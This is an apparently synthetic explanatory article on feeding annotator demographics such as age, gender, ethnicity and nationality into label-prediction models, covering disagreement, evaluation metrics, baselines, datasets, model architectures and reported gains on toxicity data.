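# Annotator demographics as input features for label prediction: gains, limits and the risks of using ethnicity and nationality

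## Annotator disagreement and the prediction of individual labels

Annotator demographics are facts about the people who label data for machine learning, such as their age, gender, nationality or ethnicity. An ordinary text classifier takes a text and returns one label, such as "ironic" or "not ironic". Some researchers in natural language processing, the computer analysis of human language, build classifiers that also take one annotator's demographic profile, the full combination of attributes recorded for that person. These classifiers predict the label that annotator chose.

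Predicting individual labels is useful because people who label the same text often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and found some disagreement on 85% of them. The figure is high partly because the researchers oversampled the kinds of comment that had split opinion most in a pilot.

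### Why annotators disagree

Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, trace disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. A short reply can be ambiguous without the conversation around it. Vague guidelines leave annotators to interpret labels for themselves, and a fine-grained scale allows more disagreement than a yes-or-no question. Annotators also have different lasting habits of judgement, and they can be inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. When a person's own answer varies, even a detailed description of that person cannot predict which answer they will give.

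Other differences between annotators persist. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) gives figures for 348 people who labelled English tweets as sexist or not. One labelled 93.0% of their tweets as sexist, and another labelled 10.5%. Part of this spread may come from the texts, because the annotators worked in groups of six and each group read different tweets.

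Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, separated the hatefulness of a comment from the annotator's "severity", which here means a reluctance to pick higher ratings. They gave annotators overlapping sets of comments and fitted a statistical model to the ratings. In that model, the log-odds of choosing one rating over the rating just below it equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the question, minus the annotator's severity, minus a constant for that step of the scale. The severity estimates had a reliability of 94%, which suggests that some people are consistently more reluctant than others to call a comment hateful. The model does not include age, gender or origin, so it does not show whether severity varies with any of them.

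### What a majority vote discards

Dataset builders have usually dealt with disagreement by taking a vote. Suppose someone posts "They've moved the meeting to 8 a.m." and another user replies "Can't wait." Five annotators judge whether the reply is ironic. Annotators A, B and D say it is, and C and E say it is not.

Annotators A, B and D label an item "ironic", and C and E label it "not ironic". The majority label is "ironic", and the soft label, which is the share of annotators who chose each label, is 0.6 ironic and 0.4 not ironic. The majority label alone doesn't distinguish a 3–2 vote from a 5–0 vote. The soft label does, but ten different sets of three annotators could have produced it, and only the individual labels show which three chose "ironic".

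These losses occur in real datasets such as EXIST, a series of competitions on detecting sexism, in which six annotators label each tweet. In the conventional single-label evaluation, a label needs more than three votes, and the organisers remove items without a majority (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of EXIST 2025*), which excludes the tweets that divide annotators most evenly.

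A majority vote can also discard the judgement of a large minority. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had more than a hundred people rate the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. About a third of all the ratings were "unsafe", yet in 30% of the conversations the majority chose "safe" where an in-house expert had chosen "unsafe". The reverse happened in only 4%.

Labels can be informative even when annotators often disagree. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 13,036 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was only 0.29. The averaged ratings still correlated at 0.67 with earlier scores that other people had produced by a different method.

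Once disagreement counts as information, it matters who the annotators are, but for a long time few datasets recorded this. Pei and Jurgens cite a 2020 review in which 12 of 63 offensive-language datasets came with detailed information about the annotators. Researchers who did consider demographics had different reasons. The EXIST organisers chose annotators by gender and age group to limit bias in the labels, as Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Overview of EXIST 2023*. Kumar and colleagues wanted to know for whom existing filters work, and found that when Google's Perspective classifier rated a comment 90% likely to be toxic, only half of their participants agreed. Aroyo and colleagues are the most open about the theoretical assumption, which is that demographics can serve as proxies for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. A proxy is a recorded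 feature that predicts because it correlates with something nobody recorded, and how well these proxies work has to be tested. Some groups do label differently on average, but that difference may be of little help in predicting how any one member will label.

### Two targets and their measures

A model of disagreement can predict the soft label or the individual labels. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared task, a public competition in which every team worked on the same data, covered both (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). In Task A, teams predicted the soft label of each test item. In Task B, they predicted the label each individual annotator had given, which is known in the literature as perspectivist prediction. The organisers supplied four datasets, on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference between sentences. All four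 included the annotators' identifiers, age and gender, and three included further attributes. Using this information was optional. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

Predictions of the five individual labels can be averaged into a soft label, as the three highest-ranked teams did. The individual labels can't be recovered from the soft label, because 0.6 and 0.4 don't show that A, B and D were the three annotators who chose the majority label.

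For soft labels without a natural order, such as ironic and not ironic, the organisers used the Manhattan distance. It is the sum, over all labels, of the absolute difference between the predicted share and the observed share. If a system predicts 0.8 ironic and 0.2 not ironic for the reply above, its distance is

|0.8 − 0.6| + |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.4.

A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 2 is the worst possible result on a single item. The majority label, treated as a prediction of 1.0 ironic, is 0.8 away from the observed shares. Those shares are imprecise when few people voted. In a pilot by Kumar and colleagues, ten people rated each comment, and after five ratings 78% of the comments were within 10% of their ten-person average.

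The Wasserstein distance suits ordered labels, such as a sarcasm scale from 1 to 6. It is the smallest total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where each share of answers moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. If everyone answered 3, a prediction that everyone answers 4 has a distance of 1, and a prediction that everyone answers 6 has a distance of 3. The Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases.

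The simplest measure for individual labels is the error rate. The LeWiDi organisers computed the share of wrong labels on each item and then averaged over the items. In the meeting example, a model that sees only the text has to predict the same label for all five annotators. Its best choice is "ironic", which is wrong for C and E, so its error rate on this item is at least 0.4. When all annotators agree, a text-only model can reach an error rate of zero, so knowledge of the annotators can improve on a perfect text model only where they disagree.

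On ordered scales, mean absolute error replaces the error rate. It is the average gap between the predicted and actual ratings. LeWiDi divided this gap by the range of the scale to make different scales comparable. On a scale from 1 to 6, a prediction of 4 for an annotator who chose 2 is off by two points, or 0.4 of the range.

Two other measures, F1 and AUC, are common outside LeWiDi. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a model's predictions of a label that are right) and recall (the share of true cases of that label that the model finds). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. If 70 of 100 labels are "not ironic", a model that always predicts "not ironic" has an error rate of 0.30 but a macro F1 of only 0.41, because its F1 for "ironic" is zero. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve,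 is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, though many papers multiply the value by 100.

### Baselines, controls and splits

LeWiDi had two official baselines, a random guess and the most frequent label in the training data. On the irony data of Task B, their error rates were 0.499 and 0.316. The second baseline achieved its lower error rate without any information about the text or the annotator. A team can beat both baselines with a good text model alone, so the leaderboard cannot show whether demographic features help.

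Measuring the gain from demographic features requires a text-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same individual labels without any information about the annotator. The gain is the score with demographic features minus the baseline's score on the same split of the data. This comparison rules out better modelling of the text as the source of the improvement.

A model that receives demographics may beat the text-only baseline by recognizing individual annotators rather than by learning about groups. If only one annotator in the data is a 61-year-old Portuguese woman with a doctorate, her profile identifies her, and the model can learn her personal habits from it. An ID baseline is a model that receives each annotator's unique identifier and no demographics. The comparison shows that demographics add something beyond the recognition of individuals only if the demographic model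 clearly beats the ID baseline.

In a shuffled control, the researcher randomly reassigns the profiles among the annotators and retrains the model. If the gain from adding profiles disappears, the extra inputs and parameters alone did not produce it. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) reports one hate speech setting in which the AUC was 64.73 from text alone, 64.54 with shuffled profiles and 66.01 with the real ones. The gain of 1.28 points therefore depended on matching the profiles to the right annotators. A shuffled control needs care when the same annotators appear in training and test, because a false profile still identifies an annotator as well as the real one did if it is unique and stays the same throughout.

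How the data is split determines which of these explanations are possible. In an instance split, the test texts are new but the test annotators also appear in training. A model therefore cannot succeed by memorizing how a text was labelled, but it can still succeed by memorizing how particular people label. In an annotator split, no test annotator appears in training, so the model cannot rely on recognizing individuals. LeWiDi 2025 used an instance split for every dataset, which Leonardelli and colleagues name as a limitation because a deployed system will encounter people who were not in its training data.

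Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) built *PERSEVAL*, a framework for testing models that predict individual labels, around the annotator split, in which test annotators are absent from the training data. They point out that an annotator ID alone is useless in this split because the model has learned nothing about the test annotators. To test ID models, they have to release a few labels from each test annotator.

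Testing on new annotators can still leak information, because the training data may contain the same texts with other people's labels. When Lo and colleagues allowed this overlap on the DICES conversations, the macro F1 of their text-only baseline, which uses no information about annotators, rose from 0.340 to 0.440. Cai and Zafarani avoid the problem by holding out both comments and annotators.

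### The main datasets

Most experiments with demographic features draw on a small number of datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Annotators | Labels per annotator | Attributes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPICo | Irony of a reply to a post, in nine languages | 506 | about 186 on average | gender, age, nationality, ethnicity, student or employment status |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness part) | Offensiveness of Reddit comments, 1 to 5 | 262 | 50 | gender, race, age, education, occupation |
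| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 123 | 350 | gender, race or ethnicity, age group, education |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Ten questions on each social media comment | 11,143 | 26 comments | gender, age, race, education, income, political ideology, sexuality, parenthood |
| Kumar toxicity data | Toxicity of comments, five-point scale | 17,280 | 20 per survey | gender, age, race, education, income, political ideology, sexuality, importance of religion |
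| EXIST (tweets, training set) | Sexism in English and Spanish tweets | about 725 | about 57 | gender, age group, ethnicity, education, country |

The most important column is the number of labels per annotator. Every DICES-350 annotator judged all 350 conversations, so a model tested on an instance split can learn a great deal about each of them. In Measuring Hate Speech, it has at most about two dozen comments per person. A larger DICES set contains 990 conversations, and 173 people in India and the United States each labelled part of it.

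POPQUORN has 1,484 annotators across four tasks, including politeness and reading comprehension. Pei and Jurgens recruited them to match the population of the United States by sex, age and race. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) adds occupation to the attributes that Pei and Jurgens analyse for offensiveness. Pei and Jurgens speculated that background would matter most for borderline comments and weighted their selection towards them. DICES consists of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers, and Kennedy and colleagues oversampled comments that they expected to be hateful or supportive. None of these collections resembles an ordinary stream of posts, so a gain measured on them may be larger than the gain on everyday text.

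Papers that use Measuring Hate Speech can also be hard to compare. The dataset's original description lists 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, whereas Lo and colleagues count 39,565 texts and 7,912 annotators in the version they used, or about 17 labels per person. The number of annotations per comment also varies widely. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), 70 reference comments have more than 200 annotations each, while Cai and Zafarani put the average at 2.7 per comment.

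The overall hate speech question has three possible answers, "no", "unclear" and "yes". Cai and Zafarani delete the "unclear" labels to get a binary task. They found that this reduced median disagreement to 7.7% of its level with all three answers, so the deletion removed most of the disagreement that demographic features might have explained. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) instead counts every score above zero as hate.

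In EXIST, annotators work in blocks of six. Everyone in a block labels the same tweets, and no other block labels them. The training set has 348 annotators for English and 390 for Spanish, with 13 in both. They come from 45 countries, and *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) counts 266 combinations of attributes among them, so each combination has fewer than three annotators on average.

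## How demographic attributes are fed into a classifier

The designer of a classifier must convert each annotator's questionnaire answers into numbers and decide where in the model to combine them with the text. This second choice limits what the model can learn. Some designs can learn only that a group uses a label more often than other groups do, while others can also learn that a group reads certain texts differently.

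### From questionnaire to numbers

F, an invented annotator, judges replies for irony in the MultiPICo dataset. She is 35, was born in Brazil, has Portuguese nationality and lives in Germany. Her ethnicity is "Mixed", and her employment status is missing.

Most researchers sort annotators' ages into groups, but the groups differ between studies. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025) describes McMaster University's entry to the 2025 shared task, which used five age groups. The text lists both 25–35 and 35–44, so a 35-year-old would fit two groups, although the tables end the younger group at 34. *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification* (Tahaei and Bergler, 2025) used the three age groups of the EXIST sexism data, one of which covers ages 23 to 45. Merging datasets makes consistent grouping harder. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues,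 2025) combined five datasets, and its age categories include five-year and ten-year ranges alongside "gen z" and "millennial". Wide groups give the model more labels per category, but it then can't distinguish a 23-year-old from a 45-year-old by age.

Questions about origin produce many small categories. The MultiPICo annotators have 33 nationalities, six of which occur only once. Sanghani and colleagues left nationality, country of birth and student status out of their final irony model because the model performed worse in preliminary tests that included every attribute. They suspect that nationality, ethnicity, country of birth and country of residence largely repeat one another and add noise. Their classifier therefore receives F's age group, gender, ethnicity, country of residence and employment status, but not her Portuguese nationality or Brazilian birthplace.

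An attribute is also useful only if it varies between annotators. In the shared task's paraphrase data, all four annotators were master's students, so a classifier cannot use education to tell them apart.

F's missing employment status usually becomes its own category, "unknown". In MultiPICo, this category contains 109 annotators (21.5%), who may have little in common. In the shared task's sarcasm data, the unknown category for gender covers blank entries, expired records and annotators who had revoked their consent. The model therefore learns an average for "unknown" over people whose records are incomplete for different reasons.

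The categories then need numerical codes. Tahaei and Bergler number them: gender is 1 or 2, age group is 1 to 3 and ethnicity is 1 to 8. This is compact, but it imposes an order and equal spacing on ethnicities, which have neither. A one-hot vector avoids this by giving each category its own position. F's age group, the third of five, becomes (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Joining the one-hot vectors of all attributes gives a multi-hot vector. The five attributes in the McMaster irony model have 5, 3, 6, 23 and 7 possible values, so F's multi-hot vector would have 44 positions, five of which contain a 1.

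Sanghani and colleagues instead use learned embeddings, which replace each category with a short list of numbers that are adjusted during training. They use eight numbers per attribute, so F's profile becomes a list of 40. Looking up an embedding is equivalent to multiplying a one-hot vector by a learned matrix, so it adds no information about the annotator. If only one person belongs to a category, that person's labels alone determine its eight numbers.

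### Concatenating the profile with the text

Xu and Jurgens write models of this kind in the common form p(y_ij | h_i, e_j), the probability that annotator j gives item i the label y_ij, given a vector h_i for the text and a vector e_j for the annotator. The models differ mainly in how they combine h_i and e_j.

The simplest method is concatenation, which places one vector after the other. In the McMaster system, a pretrained language model called RoBERTa-Large turns the post and reply into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The system appends F's 40 numbers, normalises the resulting 1,064 and passes them to a linear classifier. For each label, the classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products to get a score, or logit. The system repeats this for every annotator of the reply and averages the predictions into a soft label.

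### Why a linear layer can learn only a base-rate shift

Let h(x) be the vector for text x and e(d) the vector for profile d. The weight matrix of a linear layer that receives both has a block of columns for the text, W_t, and a block for the profile, W_d. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the logits are

logits(x, d) = W_t h(x) + W_d e(d) + b,

where b is a constant. Now compare F with another annotator, G, on the same text:

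logits(x, F) − logits(x, G) = W_d [e(F) − e(G)].

The text term cancels, so the difference between the model's scores for F and G is the same for every text. The model can learn that F labels replies "ironic" more often than G does (a base-rate shift), but not that she does so only for certain kinds of reply. Training the text encoder further doesn't help, because h(x) is still the same for every annotator.

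The same algebra applies to inputs other than annotator attributes. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an overview of ways to make a neural network depend on a second input, shows that concatenating the second input and then applying a linear layer is equivalent to adding a bias that depends on that input. *Bilinear Representation for Language-based Image Editing Using Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reaches the same result for image editing.

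This kind of model also cannot represent interactions between attributes. Each attribute has its own embedding, so W_d e(d) is a sum of separate terms for age, gender, ethnicity and so on. The term for "woman" is the same at every age and in every country, so the model cannot learn a pattern that holds for young women but not for young men or older women.

Sometimes it is enough for demographic attributes to shift the base rate of a label. In the rating model of Kennedy and colleagues, an annotator's severity changes the log-odds by the same amount for every comment. A linear layer on concatenated text and demographic features makes nearly the same assumption, but it predicts severity from demographics instead of estimating it for each person.

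The shift is constant in log-odds but not in probability. With two labels, the difference between the logits is the log-odds of "ironic", and a log-odds of 0 corresponds to the threshold probability of 0.5. Suppose the model adds 2 for annotator G. A reply at −1 rises to +1, so its probability rises from 0.27 to 0.73 and the predicted label changes. A reply at +1 rises to +3, which raises its probability from 0.73 to 0.95 without changing the label. The shift changes predicted labels only for texts close enough to the threshold.

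Now suppose F and G disagree about two replies, in opposite directions. The first is the "Can't wait" that follows the news of an 8 a.m. meeting. In the second exchange, someone writes "The printer works again" and the reply is "Will wonders never cease." F finds only the meeting reply ironic, and G finds only the printer reply ironic. Let m and r be the model's text scores for the meeting and printer replies, and let f and g be the amounts it adds for F and G. To predict all four labels correctly, the model needs

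m + f > 0 and r + g > 0, but r + f < 0 and m + g < 0.

Adding the two inequalities for "ironic" gives m + r + f + g > 0. Adding the two for "not ironic" gives m + r + f + g < 0. No four numbers satisfy both, so at least one prediction must be wrong. The linear column below uses m = 1, r = −1, f = 0 and g = 2.

| Reply and annotator | Actual label | Linear layer: log-odds (probability of "ironic") | With a hidden layer |
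|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, F | ironic | 1 (0.73) | 2 (0.88) |
| Printer, F | not ironic | −1 (0.27) | −2 (0.12) |
| Meeting, G | not ironic | 3 (0.95) | −2 (0.12) |
| Printer, G | ironic | 1 (0.73) | 2 (0.88) |

The linear layer gets three of the four right, whereas a text-only model could get at most two, but it wrongly predicts that G labels everything ironic. Demographic features can therefore improve accuracy even when the model misrepresents how the annotators differ.

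### The small effect of layer normalisation

The McMaster system applies layer normalisation before the linear classifier, so it does not fit the formula exactly. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of all 1,064 numbers from each of them, divides the results by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. Because the standard deviation depends on the text and the profile together, their contributions cannot be completely separated.

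The effect is likely to be small, because the profile supplies only 40 of the 1,064 numbers. Assume that the text's numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the same is true of F's profile. The overall standard deviation is then 1. If the numbers in G's profile are twice as spread out, it becomes

√[(1,024 × 1 + 40 × 4) / 1,064] ≈ 1.05.

Each text feature's contribution to G's logits shrinks by the same proportion, about 5%, so the model still cannot give more weight to one kind of wording for G and less to another.

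### How a hidden layer lets text and profile interact

A hidden layer removes the limit if it applies a nonlinear function after adding the text and profile terms together. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let s be +1 for the meeting reply and −1 for the printer reply, and let p be +1 for F and −1 for G. Two hidden units are enough to compute

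log-odds = 2 × [ReLU(s + p) + ReLU(−s − p) − 1].

If s and p have the same sign, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the log-odds are +2. If the signs differ, both units output 0 and the log-odds are −2. These are the values in the last column of the table, and all four predictions are correct.

A hidden layer can combine attributes, so the effect of gender, for example, may depend on age. It can also learn to respond to one exact combination of attributes, which singles out an annotator if nobody else has that combination. The model cannot distinguish between annotators with the same profile.

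Another way to make text and profile interact is to multiply them. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) multiply each word feature in a linear classifier by an indicator that is 1 if the annotator belongs to a category and 0 otherwise. Each word-category pair then has its own weight, so "wonders" could count towards irony for one age group and against it for another. With 10,000 words and 44 categories, the classifier would need 440,000 of these weights and would learn many of them from very few labels.

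Kamruzzaman and colleagues use these weights to study the datasets. For each attribute, they take the 200 most influential words and test whether the words' weights fall in a similar order for two groups, such as liberals and conservatives. A negative correlation means that words that raise the predicted rating for one group tend to lower it for the other. F and G show this pattern, which a base-rate shift cannot represent.

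Neural networks can multiply learned features in place of words. *Feature-wise transformations* describes a general form,

γ(e) ⊙ h + β(e),

in which the profile determines a scale γ and an offset β for each feature of the text, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. If every scale is 1, only the offset remains, and a linear layer that follows can again produce only a base-rate shift. Other scales let the profile strengthen, suppress or reverse individual features.

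*Jury Learning* (2022) concatenates a text vector with embeddings for the individual annotator and for the annotator's groups. The result goes through three "cross" layers, which multiply features together to model their interactions explicitly, and through three ordinary dense layers. The design comes from recommender systems, which similarly predict how one person will react to one item. The group embeddings draw on the labels of every member, and the annotator embedding captures how a person differs from those groups. The model can therefore represent two people with the same profile differently, provided that both appear in the training data.

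*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* keeps concatenation but changes how the profile vector is built. All its models have two dense layers, which lets text and profile interact if there is a nonlinear function between the layers. The profile vector is either a multi-hot vector, the output of the text encoder applied to the attributes, or a learned projection of the multi-hot vector. The projection has its own training objective, which moves the vectors of people who labelled the same text together if they chose the same label and apart if they did not. The resulting distances reflect how people labelled, whereas one-hot codes place all categories equally far apart. But the projection's only input is the profile, so two annotators with identical profiles have identical vectors no matter how often they disagree.

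### Describing the annotator in words

A profile can also enter the model as text. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023), which predicts how much annotators will disagree about a text, tested both a list, such as "Age: 36, Color: white, Gender: women", and an ordinary sentence. The string can describe one annotator or list everyone who labelled the text.

Orlikowski and colleagues use a minimal two-line template to predict individual labels. The first line is "Annotator: {RACE}, {AGE}, {GENDER}, {EDUCATION}" and the second is "Text: {TEXT}". They put the attributes into lower case, add articles and spell out age ranges, which gives descriptions such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree". Their ID baseline replaces the attributes with "unique identifier" and a number. They train Llama 3 8B, a large language model, with an added layer that outputs one of the possible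 ratings. This differs from prompting a model with a persona without such training, because training can change how the model uses each attribute.

The text and the profile interact here because they pass through the same transformer. In each layer, a transformer updates the vector of every token (a word or part of a word) with a weighted mix of other tokens' vectors, and the weights depend on the tokens. The vector for "wonders" can therefore change with the age on the line above. The order matters because each token in Llama can use information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the profile came after the text, the final prediction could still use both, but the vectors for the text's words would be the same for every annotator.

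A shared transformer can represent a base-rate shift, different readings of particular texts and effects that depend on several attributes at once, but it cannot distinguish annotators whose descriptions are identical. It also needs more computation than concatenation, because it has to process the text again for each new profile. With concatenation, a system can compute the text vector once and reuse it for every annotator. In experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues, adding the attributes lengthened an average run from about 30 minutes to 40 on their smallest task and from about 215 minutes to 445 on the conversations from DICES.

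Some researchers add a new token to the vocabulary for each demographic category instead of using a word such as "woman". The model learns what a new token means only from the training labels, whereas a word already has associations from the pretraining text. Those associations may help when labels are scarce, but they may also be wrong about the annotators in the dataset.

A system can encode a verbal description of the annotator in a separate transformer from the text. *LPI-RIT at LeWiDi-2025* (Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Rochester Institute of Technology that turns each profile into a sentence. For the sarcasm data, the template is "The annotator is a {gender} and {age} years old." The MultiPICo version adds nationality, ethnicity, student and employment status, and the countries of birth and residence. F's sentence includes her exact age and her birth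 in Brazil, both of which the McMaster system discards.

A sentence encoder converts this sentence into 768 numbers without access to the text to be labelled. For MultiPICo, the system reduces them to a vector z_A of 64 numbers and concatenates it with a text vector z_I of 256. The original version of the model, which Sawkar and colleagues say they followed from this point on, then computes

z_P = φ(W_P φ([z_I, z_A])),
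z_E = φ(W_E z_P + z_P).

Here φ is the softsign function, u / (1 + |u|), applied to each number separately. The matrix W_P mixes text and profile, and the φ outside it makes the effect of each depend on the other. The model uses z_E to predict the annotator's label, the item's soft label and the distribution of labels this annotator gives across all items.

This design can represent interactions only between a summary of the text and a summary of the annotator's profile. If the text vector has lost the detail that made F laugh, her profile cannot restore it. The profile sentence also replaced a one-hot annotator ID, so the revised system could no longer distinguish people with the same recorded attributes, which in the sarcasm data means any two annotators of the same age and gender.

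### Attention conditioned on the profile

Tahaei and Bergler let the profile decide which words of a tweet count most. Their Annotation-Wise Attention Network, or AWAN, adapts a method from medical text classification. RoBERTa first produces a vector for each token, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix H. A second matrix, χ, has one row for each annotator of the tweet, containing the numerical codes for gender, age group and ethnicity. AWAN then computes

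Q = W_q χ, K = W_k H,
U = softmax(QKᵀ), Z = UH.

The product QKᵀ contains a score for each token for each annotator. Softmax turns each annotator's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Each row of Z is one annotator's weighted average of the token vectors, and a shared classifier predicts a label from each row.

In one version, χ has a row for each of the 48 combinations of two genders, three age groups and eight ethnicities, and the model ignores the rows that do not apply. In the other, χ has only six rows, one for each person who labelled the tweet.

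Because the profile affects only the weights, AWAN's limits are almost the reverse of those of a linear layer on a concatenated vector. If the shared classifier is linear, an annotator's log-odds are a weighted average of the scores that the individual tokens would receive. Suppose a text has two tokens with scores of −2 and +3. A profile that gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8 produces log-odds of 2, and one that gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produces −1, so the model predicts different labels for the two annotators.

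But if both tokens score between +1 and +2, no choice of weights can bring the result below +1. AWAN has no term that depends on the profile alone, so it cannot represent an annotator who is more reluctant to call anything sexist, unless the text contains lower-scoring tokens that can be given more weight.

The numerical codes further restrict how the model can weight tokens. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between their weights changes by a fixed amount each time the ethnicity code rises by 1, so the group with code 4 always falls exactly halfway between the groups with codes 3 and 5 on that scale. The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, yet a different order would change which patterns the model can learn. One-hot codes would remove this restriction without changing the rest of the design.

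### Demographic-aware experts

A model can contain several small networks, called experts, and choose among them instead of passing every annotator through the same layers. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes DEM-MoE, a demographic-aware mixture of experts with as many experts as there are demographic groups in the data. In earlier models that gave each group its own layer, the annotator's group directly determined which layer was used, whereas DEM-MoE learns which experts to use.

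The input x is a concatenation of three vectors, for the text, the individual annotator and the demographic attributes. A small component called a gate assigns a weight to each expert, and the model uses only the two or three experts with the highest weights:

p = softmax(W_s x + b),
output = Σ p_j f_j(x), summed over the selected experts.

Here f_j(x) is the output of expert j. If the gate gives three experts weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the model selects two, the expert weighted 0.2 has no influence on that prediction. A final linear layer turns the combined output into a rating. Additional training objectives keep all the experts in use, make their outputs more different from each other, and influence how much the use of experts differs between groups within an attribute.

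None of the experts belongs to a particular group. The gate receives the text and the annotator's vector as well as the demographics, so F might use one pair of experts for the meeting reply and another for the printer reply. DEM-MoE can therefore represent base-rate shifts, different readings of particular texts and combinations of attributes. A sufficiently large ordinary network could too, but Xu and colleagues argue that separate experts make group patterns easier to learn, particularly when some groups have few labels. They also note as a limitation that the model doesn't explicitly represent combined identities, such as being both young and Black.

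Xu and colleagues tested whether the experts correspond to demographics by comparing how much each group used each expert. Usage differed clearly between groups, most of all between racial groups in the politeness data. But a group's usage is an average over its members, and the gate also receives a vector for each member, so in a small group a few people with unusual labeling habits could produce the same difference.

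DEM-MoE has an annotator vector, while the McMaster system and AWAN have no parameters for individual people when they predict labels for irony and sexism. The vector lets DEM-MoE distinguish two annotators with the same demographic profile, as long as both have labels in the training data. Annotators who are new at test time all receive the same default vector, which the program sets at random when it creates the model, so only their demographics distinguish them.

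## The gains that have been reported

Models of almost every design described so far have beaten some baseline, but few published comparisons change only the demographic features. The model and its baseline may also differ in their training labels, the size of their text encoders or the information they were given about individual annotators, and any of these differences could account for the improvement.

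### The first large results, on toxicity ratings

*Jury Learning* tested its model on the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, which uses ratings from 0 to 4. The test set contained 5,000 new comments with 24,545 ratings, and most of the annotators had also rated comments in the training set.

A standard classifier, trained on aggregated ratings to make one prediction per comment, had a mean absolute error of 0.90 on the five-point scale. The new model's error was 0.81, or 0.09 lower, when it received annotators' groups without their IDs. Adding the IDs reduced the error by another 0.20, to 0.61.

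The first reduction can't be credited to demographics alone. The group model also had cross layers and dense layers that the standard classifier lacked, and these trained for eight more epochs after the language model was frozen. *Jury Learning* doesn't report results for a version with the extra layers but no group information, which would have separated the two effects.

Two other results from the paper are more striking, but they come from the full model, which includes annotator IDs. When predicting the average rating that ten particular people gave to a comment, the full model had an error of 0.27 across 550 such groups, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. The full model also narrowed the gap in error between demographic groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, and the full model reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62. Both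 results show that information about the annotators improves predictions, but not how much of the improvement comes from demographics.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same dataset to predict how people would rate comments that target their own group. They gave RoBERTa each comment together with a written description of the annotator. One passage covered demographics, including race, gender, age, education, politics and religion. Another covered the annotator's answers to a short survey that asked, for example, which kinds of website they used, whether they had been a target of toxic comments and whether they considered such comments a problem.

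| Information besides the comment | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics and ID | 0.85 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

Demographics and the survey answers each reduced the error by about 10%, and together they reduced it by 22%. On ratings by members of the targeted group, the combined model had an error of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for the baseline.

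The combined result may come partly from identifying individual annotators. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers usually identifies one person.

The baseline in this study learned from each comment's average rating, whereas the other models learned from individual ratings. That sounds like an unfair comparison, but it matters little here because the models minimise squared error. If a comment has n ratings y₁, …, yₙ with average ȳ, and the model predicts f, then

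Σ(f − yⱼ)² = n(f − ȳ)² + Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)².

The last term does not depend on f. A text-only model therefore has the same best prediction whether it learns from the individual ratings or from their average, provided that every comment has the same number of ratings, as nearly all do in this dataset. This makes the baseline close to a proper text-only baseline. The remaining difference is that a model trained on individual ratings makes about five times as many updates in one pass through the data.

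Both studies found a reduction of 0.09, although one used learned group vectors and the other used English sentences. This is reasonable evidence, though from a single dataset, that the profiles in the Kumar data help to predict ratings when the annotators are already familiar to the model.

Other results from Fleisig and colleagues suggest caution about differences of this size. When they trained models with one attribute at a time, race gave an error of 0.88, the same as with text only. The importance of religion gave 0.92, and gender, education, political leaning and LGBT status each gave 1.0.

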